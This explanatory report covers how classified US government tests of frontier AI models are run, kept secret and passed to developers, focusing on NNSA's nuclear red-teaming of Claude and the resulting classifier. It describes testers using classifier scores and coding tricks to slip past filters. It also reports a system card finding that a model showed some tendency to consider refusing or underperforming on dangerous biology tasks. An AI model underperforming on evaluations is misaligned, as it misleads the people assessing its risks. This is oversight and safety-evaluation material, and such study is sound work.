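# How the results of classified AI model tests are reported, and who can check them

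## Classified tests of AI models and why their scores are withheld

A classified test of an AI model is one whose questions, answers, scores or criteria are legally secret, so that only people with official permission may see them. Governments run such tests because some of the abilities that worry them, such as helping someone build a nuclear weapon or break into a power grid, overlap with knowledge the state already keeps secret. Judging whether a model has described a weapon component accurately requires knowing how the component works, and the people who know may not legally disclose it. In the United States, several agencies now test the most capable commercial systems, known as frontier models, under these conditions, often before their public release.

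After a classified test, the public gets at most a short conclusion in words, usually without scores or methods. It may appear in an official statement or in the developer's system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. How much to trust the conclusion depends on what happened to the evidence before publication. Information is first lost when officials decide that the score itself is secret.

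### The testing bodies

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, tests models for nuclear and radiological risk. It leads that work for the whole government, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, and can call on the department's national laboratories, some of which design the weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, tests models for cyber attack risk. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that expanded the NSA's role by having it decide which models are capable enough to warrant a voluntary government review before release.

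Companies mostly deal with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Most documents about its tests use the name CAISI. According to the same report, its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

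CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is small and has to borrow expertise. It does so through a taskforce it chairs, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the members when it was founded in November 2024: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. One of the ten laboratories, Pacific Northwest, announced its membership in PNNL (2024). By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities.

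### From one pilot to standing agreements

NNSA began testing Claude, Anthropic's model family, in April 2024. Its staff "red-teamed" the model, meaning they tried to make it reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the work started with Claude 3 Sonnet, moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would run as a pilot until the following February. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. The company did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

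In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum that turned this kind of arrangement into a programme. The Commerce Department's institute would lead voluntary unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others, while the Energy Department would handle nuclear risk. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of a model's capacity for offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department's NNSA had the same time to build up its own testing, with automated question sets, an interface for human red-teamers and facilities able to use secret weapons data. Once NNSA received a model at the right level of classification, it was to finish a first evaluation within 30 days. For classified testing of chemical and biological threats, the memorandum called only for a roadmap and a pilot project.

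The programme continued after the change of president. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, renegotiated from earlier ones. It also reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased. It says the agreements "support" testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* goes further, saying that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST does not break down the evaluation total, so the number of classified tests is unknown.

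### What the developer hands over

Secret questions cannot leave a secure network, so the model has to be brought onto that network. The 2024 memorandum asked for technical and legal tools to move commercial models into government facilities quickly and safely. For the first NNSA tests, Anthropic relied on its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud system authorised across its whole enterprise to process secret weapons data, also built with Amazon. It listed engineering, simulation and data analysis as uses, but not the testing of commercial models.

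Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. A model sold to the public refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters may catch others. If it refuses a question about weapons, the tester learns about the safeguards but not about what the model knows. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. For nuclear tests, the 2024 memorandum also called for testing models both as delivered and, where appropriate, after extra training that could improve their performance.

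Testers may also get information about the defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government red-teamers direct access to the scores of its classifiers, which label conversations as harmful or benign, so that they could see how close each attempt came to detection. Findings from such a session therefore apply to one version of a model under one set of defences, tested by people who know more than an ordinary attacker would.

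### The rules of secrecy

Two separate bodies of law govern the results, and they work differently.

A presidential order, Executive Order 13526, sets the general rules for classification and is reproduced in the White House's *Classified National Security Information*. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, if it falls into one of eight categories, and if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way that the official can identify or describe. The level is "Confidential" for expected damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. One category covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that relate to national security, and a government score for a model's hacking ability fits easily within it. Another covers the development of weapons of mass destruction.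 The official must also set a date for the classification to end, which is ten years away by default and at most 25 years away in ordinary cases.

Nuclear weapons information instead falls under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified or removed from the category. The same three levels apply. Under the department's current rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted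 Data until the head of the department's classification office has ruled on it. Documents that contain Restricted Data never become public automatically.

The rule also applies to private companies and anyone else who generates information that could be Restricted Data. The Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary may classify such information even where no government contract exists. A company that wrote its own thorough test of nuclear weapons design could therefore produce classified information. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says that a private company can hardly assess nuclear risks alone because the subject is so sensitive.

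Nuclear and cyber scores become secret in different ways. To classify a cyber score, an official must decide to do so, be able to describe the harm its release could cause, and set a date for declassification. A nuclear score that reveals anything within the statutory definition is secret from the start and stays secret until someone acts to release it.

Controlled unclassified information is not classified, but officials may share it only under set rules. The Department of Energy has said the category is meant to protect commercial and private interests and the effective running of government. Nuclear information has its own variant. The department's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* recounts that in 1982 Congress told the department to restrict certain sensitive but unclassified information, partly out of fear of terrorism. A test result can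 therefore be unclassified and still be withheld from the public, though a company's staff may be allowed to see it, as happened with a list of warning signs that NNSA gave Anthropic.

A clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a certain level. The holder must also need to know the particular information for their work. A cleared cyber specialist at the NSA, for example, has no automatic right to read NNSA's nuclear results.

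### How a score gives a secret away

It is less obvious why a test score such as "seven out of ten" should be secret than why a weapon's design is. An invented example helps explain the reason.

Suppose a bakery keeps its honey glaze recipe secret, and a dozen cookbooks have printed conflicting guesses at it. Some say to heat the honey to 105 degrees, some to 112, and some to 118. The owner wants to know whether a chatbot trained on cookbooks can work out the recipe, so the head baker asks it ten questions and grades the answers.

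Marking a model's answer correct can reveal classified information even when the answer itself has already been published. Suppose a model is asked for a secret temperature and answers 112, a figure already in print. If a grader who knows the true value marks the answer correct, anyone who sees the mark learns that the figure is right and can rule out other guesses.

The Energy Department has long had a rule against marks of this kind. Its bulletin *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate classified information or confirm its classified nature or technical accuracy. Cleared staff may not comment even when the information is on a public website, because confirmation can do more damage than the original leak. The current regulation, as published in the eCFR, keeps the ban. Both texts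 concern published literature rather than the output of AI models, but the same reasoning applies because a model's answers draw largely on that literature, including its errors.

Publishing only the harmless scores would not protect the secret either, because the gaps would show which answers touch on classified information. The bulletin warns that a selective "no comment" can itself confirm a secret, so it says staff should give one standard refusal to every question in a classified subject area.

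Publishing only the total can still reveal individual marks. Ten answers, each right or wrong, allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 patterns of marks. A total of *k* right answers leaves as many patterns as there are ways to choose *k* questions out of ten. If the chatbot gets five right, 252 patterns remain and an outsider has learned little about any one answer. If it gets nine right, only ten remain. If it gets all ten right, or none, only one remains and the outsider can work out every mark. Publishing a second total can reveal more. Suppose the bakery tests a second version of the chatbot that differs from the first only in its temperature answer. If the total rises by one, the new temperature must be right.

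All of this assumes that the outsider has the questions and can put them to the same chatbot, as anyone can once it is on sale. Without the questions, the total score reveals no particular fact about the glaze, so an agency that keeps its questions secret has already removed most of the danger of confirmation.

The questions also have to stay secret because they reveal which steps are difficult. If six of the ten concern the speed of cooling, a rival who has spent years adjusting the honey learns that the difficulty lies in the cooling. In weapons programmes, the Energy Department presumes that details of the critical steps in making nuclear material are Restricted Data. A well-made test is a list of such steps, since its writers chose each item for being hard to get right and hard to do without.

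Test items that are harmless individually may still be classified together. The eCFR distinguishes two doctrines for this. Under "association", two or more unclassified facts become classified when combining them yields a classified statement. For example, it may be public that a certain honey exists and that a bakery buys from a certain valley, but together these facts identify the supplier. Under "compilation", many similar unclassified pieces become valuable enough through their selection, arrangement or completeness to warrant secrecy as a set. Ten hints scattered across ten cookbooks may reveal little until someone selects the correct ones and puts them in order to form the recipe. An answer key is almost by definition a compilation. The White House's general order on secrecy contains a similar provision.

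Published scores can help attackers even if the test questions stay secret. Someone without expertise can get plenty of answers from a model but cannot tell the good ones from the bad. Scores by topic would show them which model to use for which task, and where its advice needs a second source. A cyber result may also reveal a kind of system that the model can break into and that nobody has yet repaired. A published pass mark would reveal how much help the government considers tolerable, and so provide a limit to stay under.

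### The case for withholding

The strongest argument for secrecy is that an agency can later release a score it withheld needlessly, but cannot take back one it released wrongly. For nuclear weapons, the harm from a wrongful release does not fade, because the physics stays the same. The Energy Department booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* traces the special treatment of nuclear weapons information to the belief that these weapons are so uniquely destructive that only extraordinary measures can slow their spread.

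Another reason for secrecy is compilation, the risk that facts which are harmless on their own reveal a secret when combined. Officials can judge the item they are considering for release, but they don't know what an adversary already has, so they can't tell whether that item would complete the set. Unlike the subjects of ordinary secrets, the tested model is also for sale. A foreign weapons programme that learns one true thing about a model's nuclear answers can go on to question that model for as long as it can get a copy. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because questions that reach the internet end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory.

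These reasons for secrecy are very strong for questions, answer keys, individual marks and scores by topic. They are weaker for cyber results, some of which stop being dangerous once the affected software is fixed. They barely apply to facts about how the test was run, which don't help an attacker.

### The charge of overclassification

The government concedes that officials classify too much. The White House presented Executive Order 13526 as addressing "the problem of over-classification". The order requires yearly training in how to avoid over-classification for those who make original classification decisions, and regular reviews of classification guides. Documents also tend to keep their markings after the reasons for them have passed. The Energy Department acknowledged in its 2014 covering memorandum to the "no comment" bulletin that in many cases the markings on documents in the open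 literature no longer match their actual status. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* cites a cost of $8.8 billion for the classification system in the 2009 fiscal year, a figure that excludes the intelligence agencies and doesn't separate needless classification from the rest.

None of this evidence concerns AI tests, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a given test's secrecy is unnecessary. But the conditions for overclassification are present. An official who confirms a secret risks administrative, civil or even criminal penalties. On paper, the eCFR rule also provides for sanctions against anyone who knowingly or negligently classifies too much or too little. But a needless secret is much harder to detect than a leak, because the people with the most reason to complain cannot see it.

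Both the order and the nuclear regulation forbid officials to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. For nuclear information, however, when no existing guide covers a document, staff must protect it as at least Secret while the classification office decides, which can take 90 days. Existing guides seem unlikely to cover results from testing a new kind of technology.

Both texts also forbid secrecy used to hide inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. These motives could arise with AI tests, since an agency may have written a poor test, or a developer may have scored badly and a rival would gain from knowing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI results entirely on trust in institutions.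 A test on a dangerous subject does not always have to be kept entirely secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Such a test is easier to publish in chemistry than in weapons physics because chemistry has no counterpart to Restricted Data.

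### What could be public

The rules for US nuclear tests are a precedent for how results from classified AI tests might be released carefully. According to the eCFR, the Energy Department presumes that the fact, time, location and yield range of a nuclear test are unclassified, with "less than 20 kilotons" as an example of a range. It presumes that the exact yields of weapons are classified.

The presumption is based on a distinction between the circumstances of a test and its technical content. That distinction applies fairly well to tests of AI models, though the presumption itself covers nuclear explosions and does not bind anyone who tests AI models.

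| Detail of an AI test | What it could give away | Need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | Which facts matter and which are true | Strong |
| Marks for single answers | Which public claims are true | Strong |
| Scores by topic | Where attackers can trust the model | Strong |
| Pass mark | How much help the government tolerates | Moderate to strong |
| Exact total | Single marks, if the questions leak or the total is extreme | Moderate |
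| Total within a broad band | General ability of the model | Weak in most cases |
| Number of questions | Almost nothing by itself | Weak |
| Dates and version of the model | Almost nothing by itself | Weak |
| Type of tester (expert, novice or automated) | Almost nothing by itself | Weak |
| Whether safeguards were on | Little, unless it exposes a particular defence | Weak |

A band is safer to release than a total, as the bakery example shows. If the baker announces only that the chatbot got at least half of the answers right, but not all, 637 of the 1,024 patterns remain possible, even to someone who has the questions. An exact score of nine would have left ten. A band can still leak information when a small change in the model moves its score across a boundary, and a long series of releases could in theory together reveal something sensitive. These risks are reasons to have a classification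 officer review each release, which the nuclear rules already require for anything that might contain Restricted Data.

Both the order and the nuclear regulation recommend putting classified information in a separate addendum so that the main document can circulate freely.

Some of the details in the lower half of the table are already public for individual tests. Anthropic and NNSA disclosed when their pilot began, when it would end and which models it covered. But disclosure is uneven. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that an NSA official who discussed the government's new voluntary testing programme in August 2026 did not say which companies were taking part. Commercial discretion might explain the omission, but the arguments from confirmation and compilation do not, because knowing a company's name doesn't help anyone answer a test question.

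## How cleared testers pass findings to staff without clearances

Officials need the developer to act on a test result even when it is secret. The people who can act on it train the model, build its filters and decide when to release it, and little of that work requires a clearance. Cleared testers therefore have to convert a classified finding into a form these people are allowed to see, and each conversion removes detail. The best-documented example is the arrangement between NNSA and Anthropic.

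Suppose the bakery's head baker discovers that the chatbot gives the right cooling speed for the secret glaze when a customer pretends to be making boiled sweets. The baker wants the chatbot's makers to stop this, but they must not learn the recipe. So the baker cannot tell them the cooling speed, show them the conversation, or even say that the answer was right.

### Feedback from the secure cloud

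*Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article by Gault (2025), reported that NNSA staff test Claude in a Top Secret cloud environment and give Anthropic feedback. Their questions, the model's answers and their judgments of those answers stay in that environment with cleared people. Government officials decide what may leave, and Anthropic has no say.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 used the same words. The passage doesn't define either term, so a metric could be anything from a refusal rate to a grade of concern, and guidance could be anything from general advice about filters to the name of a subject. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own, so its uncleared staff have little other information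 about these risks.

In the bakery example, the makers might hear that their chatbot is rather more helpful with glazes than the last version, and that they should take more care with sugar work. That is true, but it would not be enough for them to find the conversation about boiled sweets.

### A list that engineers may read

After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators based on what NNSA's testers had found. These indicators are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Gault describes the list as controlled but not classified.

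Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. The company compares it to a spam filter. The comparison fits because someone building a spam filter needs to know what a fraudulent email looks like but not how the fraudster launders the money.

A list of this kind can stay unclassified because it describes conversations rather than weapons. But the more precisely an indicator describes the danger, the closer it comes to stating the secret. If the baker's list included "asks how fast to cool honey", the makers would learn that cooling matters. "Asks for exact temperatures and times when boiling sugar" would cover the dangerous question without singling it out, but it would also cover many people who make toffee. NNSA has to choose how precise to make its indicators, and only people who know the secret can judge whether it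 chose well.

Engineers who read the list don't see the findings behind it. They cannot tell which items come from something Claude revealed and which are there as a precaution, so they have trouble deciding which matter most. They also cannot see what NNSA left out, so the list would look complete even if the testers had found a serious weakness that they could not describe at an unclassified level.

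### Synthetic prompts

The engineers then had to test the classifier. Ideally they would have run it on real conversations and had weapons experts check the labels, but NNSA had to keep its material secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic wrote that this gap between a security agency and a private company was a harder problem than the technical work.

The solution was to test the classifier on invented conversations. NNSA provided some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Some were concerning and some benign, and each came with the label the classifier should give it. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle until about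 96% of the labels were correct.

This method works despite secrecy because NNSA comments only on questions, not on answers. Marking a prompt as harmful means only that someone who asks it may intend harm, and does not confirm any fact about weapons. The Energy Department's rule against comment is meant to prevent such confirmation.

The marks still give the engineers some information, mostly when NNSA disagrees with the label they expected. A disagreement shows them that they have misunderstood an indicator, but not why. Someone who collected enough of these corrections could roughly work out which subjects worry NNSA, which is a good reason to keep the prompts out of public view even if no single one is sensitive.

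A generated prompt also tends to resemble the example it came from. If NNSA's testers found an unusual way to get weapons information out of Claude and left it out of their examples, several hundred variations on those examples are unlikely to include it. High accuracy on the synthetic set is therefore much stronger evidence that the engineers understood what NNSA told them than that the classifier would catch what NNSA found.

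Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described as a limited amount. Users' conversations were less predictable than the synthetic prompts. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. An AI system then summarised several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to identify them as harmless.

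Anthropic's staff could recognise these false alarms without a clearance, because a question about the news is plainly not an attempt to design a bomb. Dangerous conversations that the classifier missed are harder for them to notice. If the danger lay in one obscure technical detail, an engineer who read the conversation would probably miss it too. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught prompts from its own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence that the system works in live use, but the red-teamers wrote prompts that they considered dangerous, and NNSA's testers may know of dangers that would not occur to them.

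| Material | NNSA's testers | Anthropic's uncleared staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified questions, answers and marks | Yes | No | No |
| High-level metrics and guidance | Yes | Yes | No |
| List of risk indicators | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example prompts from NNSA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Synthetic prompts and their labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy on the synthetic prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
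| Real conversations with users | No | Yes, within privacy limits | No |

Because the list is unclassified, it can also be shared more widely. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily adopt the tool. A company that adopted it would get a filter shaped by NNSA's tests of Claude, but would learn nothing about its own model, which may contain different information and output it in different circumstances.

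### Other routes

A developer can also employ people with clearances to deal with the agency. A company statement quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad* lists "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop" among the protections in OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department. The statement concerns the military's use of OpenAI's models, not classified tests of them, but the same people could in principle read a classified test report and discuss it with the testers.

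Unlike a written list, a cleared go-between can ask the testers whether the model had its safeguards on, notice a flawed question, or suggest a different explanation for a result. They can also judge which of the company's planned changes would address the problem. But under the usual rules, they may recommend a change to uncleared colleagues only without giving a reason that reveals the secret. Even a pattern of recommendations can reveal something. For example, if a go-between approves nine proposed filters without comment and insists on strengthening the tenth, their colleagues learn where the problem lies.

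An agency could instead brief cleared staff in a secure room, where it could share actual questions and answers. But those staff, like the go-between, could not explain what they heard to colleagues without clearances. Anthropic's account of its nuclear work does not mention any such briefings.

The most practical message is often a request to fix a particular weakness. Such a request works best when the weakness is in the safeguards rather than in the model's knowledge. A tester who gets past a filter by writing in code can describe the trick to an engineer without mentioning the secret it uncovered. CAISI and its British counterpart, which could see Anthropic's classifier scores, could point out the kinds of attempt that came closest to getting through. Nuclear testers could in principle do the same if an engineer can understand the trick without knowing its classified target.

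A request may also be legally binding. In June 2026 the government raised a potential security issue with Anthropic and ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, but it did not believe the concern justified the order. A developer in this position can disagree with the government's conclusion, but it can base its disagreement only on the evidence it has seen.

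For cyber tests, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". It does not require them to do so, so a company that submits a model for review may not learn what the reviewers found.

Findings sometimes get out by accident. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, and he attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. An unnamed US official later told the Associated Press that one of Anthropic's Mythos models had found vulnerabilities in such systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. An engineer could do even less with Warner's remark than with a "high-level metric", because it does not identify the weaknesses or the conditions of the test.

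### What uncleared staff cannot check

Anthropic's staff can judge whether the scores from a biology test are reliable when they are allowed to see the evidence. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes scored very well on a set of computational tasks. The tasks were supposed to measure its ability to work out the answers, but testing showed that it could look some of them up in the scientific literature or recall them from training. In another test, the model gave better answers than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because they depended on human graders.

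A nuclear test could have either fault, and uncleared staff would have to accept the metric they received without knowing whether it was too high or too low. They also couldn't tell whether a model gave a poor answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it was reluctant to share it. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that even a version without safeguards showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. An agency that saw only weak answers might conclude that the model knew little.

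Even a correct score can mislead an engineer who doesn't know how the testers calculated it, because different methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. On a set of biology questions meant to test creative thinking, Claude Opus 4 had an average score of 0.45. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, the score was 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which attempt was right. Whether that reasoning applies to a nuclear test depends on how easily an attacker could check an answer, and that information may itself be classified.

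Staff who can see the evidence can also revise what counts as a pass. In one trial described in the Claude Opus 4.6 card, experts used the model to write a protocol for making a difficult virus, and graders counted their critical errors. Anthropic had originally treated an average of fewer than 4.5 errors out of 18 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it thought better represented the difficulties people would face in practice. Uncleared staff can't question NNSA's standard in this way because they have never seen it.

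Anthropic might not be able to solve this problem by repeating the nuclear test itself, because its own results could also be Restricted Data. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. An engineer who reproduced NNSA's finding might likewise be forbidden to show it to colleagues.

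Engineers without clearances also cannot fully check their own repairs. If NNSA reports a weakness and Anthropic retrains the model to remove it, the engineers can check that the classifier now labels the synthetic prompts correctly and that the model refuses them. But they can't check whether the testers' original method still gets the secret out of the model, because they don't know what that method was. Only another classified test can show whether it does. The 2024 memorandum allowed NNSA up to 30 days for a first evaluation, and if a second took as long, the company would have to delay its release or go ahead without the result.

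The tested version may also differ from the one the company sells. Some of the biology trials for Claude Opus 4.6 used an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic compared the two versions on automated tests to check that their abilities were similar. Anthropic has no nuclear test it could use for the same comparison. The comparison matters because versions from different stages of training varied in their strengths, with some doing better on weapons questions and others on cyber attack.

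These gaps matter most when Anthropic decides whether to release a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, three teams (for biology, cyber and the pace of AI research) tested the model and wrote a report, which another team reviewed and criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic designed this process so that people other than the testers would examine the evidence. For nuclear risk, the reviewers can examine only a summary unless they also have clearances.

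A cleared employee might know that the summary understates the problem but be unable to tell a Responsible Scaling Officer without the right clearance why the release should wait. The officer would then have to decide how far to trust that employee, even though the process exists so that nobody has to rely on one person's word. Clearing the officer and the chief executive would help, but the reviewing team would also need access, and the government decides who gets it.

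One argument for the arrangement is that a company can block a danger without understanding it. Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations are rare, so an overcautious filter inconveniences few people, although nuclear engineering students would be among them. A good list of indicators may be enough to build a filter. It is much less adequate for deciding whether a model is safe to release with that filter, because that depends on how much the model knows and how easily someone could get past the defences, neither of which the list covers.

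### The 2026 dispute

The channel also depends on good relations between the company and the government, which broke down in 2026. Anthropic had raised concerns about how the military would use its models and, in a passage quoted by mitú, objected to mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights. Defence agencies replied that restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage against countries that did not share these concerns, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement*. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

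The dispute disrupted some of the government's access to Anthropic's models. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, had lost access to Claude Mythos 5. But the Associated Press reported the same day that Anthropic and US agencies had recently worked together to test for vulnerabilities, even as tensions between them grew.

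The June order about foreign nationals was a separate matter. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reported that the government withdrew those restrictions after several weeks. But in early September Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, confirmed that the supply chain label still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Later that month an appeals court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, and in October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

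The effect on NNSA's work is less clear. NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so a Defense Department label would not necessarily prevent it from testing Claude. Anthropic also had good relations with the Energy Department before the dispute. It had joined the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to use AI in scientific research, and counted the nuclear classifier among its earlier projects with the department. In February 2026, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 described the NNSA partnership as continuing.

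Later cards are less informative. The findings summary in Anthropic's June card covers the model's autonomy and its chemical and biological risks, but not nuclear ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has no nuclear or radiological heading in its table of contents. The two earlier cards had one, even though Anthropic had no results to publish under it.

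Either an interruption of the tests or a revision of Anthropic's own policy would explain the change. In February Anthropic measured its models against thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. By June the thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons, so a card organised around them would have no obvious place for a nuclear section. Readers therefore cannot tell from the cards whether NNSA stopped testing Claude or, if it did, whether it has resumed. They also cannot tell from the secure cloud system that NNSA announced in June, which handles material up to the Secret level, while the original pilot was at the Top Secret level.

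If the tests did stop, the classifier could have kept running, since Anthropic already had the list and the synthetic prompts. But both came from tests of models that the company has since replaced with much more capable ones. Without NNSA, nobody could tell Anthropic's engineers whether the newer models needed additional indicators, and the company had no nuclear tests of its own to use instead.

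## What developers' system cards say about classified tests

Developers usually tell the public about classified tests of their models only in system cards. The comparison below covers only Anthropic's cards, so it doesn't show what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI or Amazon publish about such tests. Anthropic's recent cards run to more than 150 pages. Two of them include the nuclear passage quoted below, which is five sentences long and contains no verdict.

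### Five sentences on nuclear risk

In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. It dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024, two months before NNSA began testing Claude. Anthropic writes, "We do not publish the results of these evaluations", and adds that the results help the two sides develop safety measures. It also includes the line about high-level metrics and guidance, and presents the partnership as proof of its commitment to rigorous outside testing.

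In this passage, Anthropic does not report even a vague outcome, such as that NNSA had no serious concerns, that the model was no worse than the last one, or that engineers fixed a problem that came up. It also does not explain why the results stay private. NNSA decides what reaches Anthropic, but Anthropic does not say who decides whether to publish the metrics it receives. NNSA may forbid the company to publish them, or the company may prefer not to.

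The word "classified" does not appear in the passage either. Anthropic refers to "sensitive nuclear information", which could also describe unclassified material with limits on sharing. A reader of the card alone would not know that NNSA's staff work in a Top Secret environment, or that a statute restricts what they can disclose.

The passage describes a partnership to evaluate "our AI models" in general, and it also does not state that NNSA tested Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reprinted all five sentences in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, changing only "U.S." to "US". The text would be equally true if NNSA had tested both models before release, only one, or neither.

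The makers of the bakery's chatbot might print a notice on the box: "A master baker has been examining our chatbots since February. We do not publish the results." A customer would learn that an arrangement exists, but not whether the baker had ever tried the chatbot in that box.

### A verdict on four kinds of weapon

The closest thing to a conclusion about nuclear risk is in another part of the card. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets thresholds of dangerous ability. Version 2.2 sets them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one, CBRN-4, if it can substantially help the weapons programme of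 a moderately resourced state.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 "does not cross the CBRN-4 threshold". Taken literally, that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the reasons Anthropic gives are about biology. The summary of the decision cites the model's performance on biology tasks and a trial in which it helped experts more than earlier models had. It also describes CBRN-4 as raising a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. In the chapter on weapons, Anthropic explains that it concentrates on biological risks and relies on partners to assess the other three. The published evidence therefore covers only one of the four kinds of weapon in the conclusion. NNSA's metrics may well have supported the conclusion, but the card does not say that they did.

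A joint verdict on several risks can also hide a change in one of them. The Opus 4.5 card described current models as "significantly far away from" CBRN-4, although Anthropic wrote in the summary that the conclusion was less clear than it would like. Three months later, the Opus 4.6 card described them only as "short of" it. The published biology results explain the growing caution. If the nuclear results had changed greatly in either direction over the same period, the wording would not have shown it.

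In the Opus 4.5 card's discussion of state bioweapons programmes, Anthropic admits that it has a limited understanding of who might build such weapons and which abilities they would need, partly because of "information access restrictions". Those restrictions must be at least as severe for nuclear weapons, because the law keeps most of the relevant knowledge secret by default.

### When nuclear risk left the thresholds

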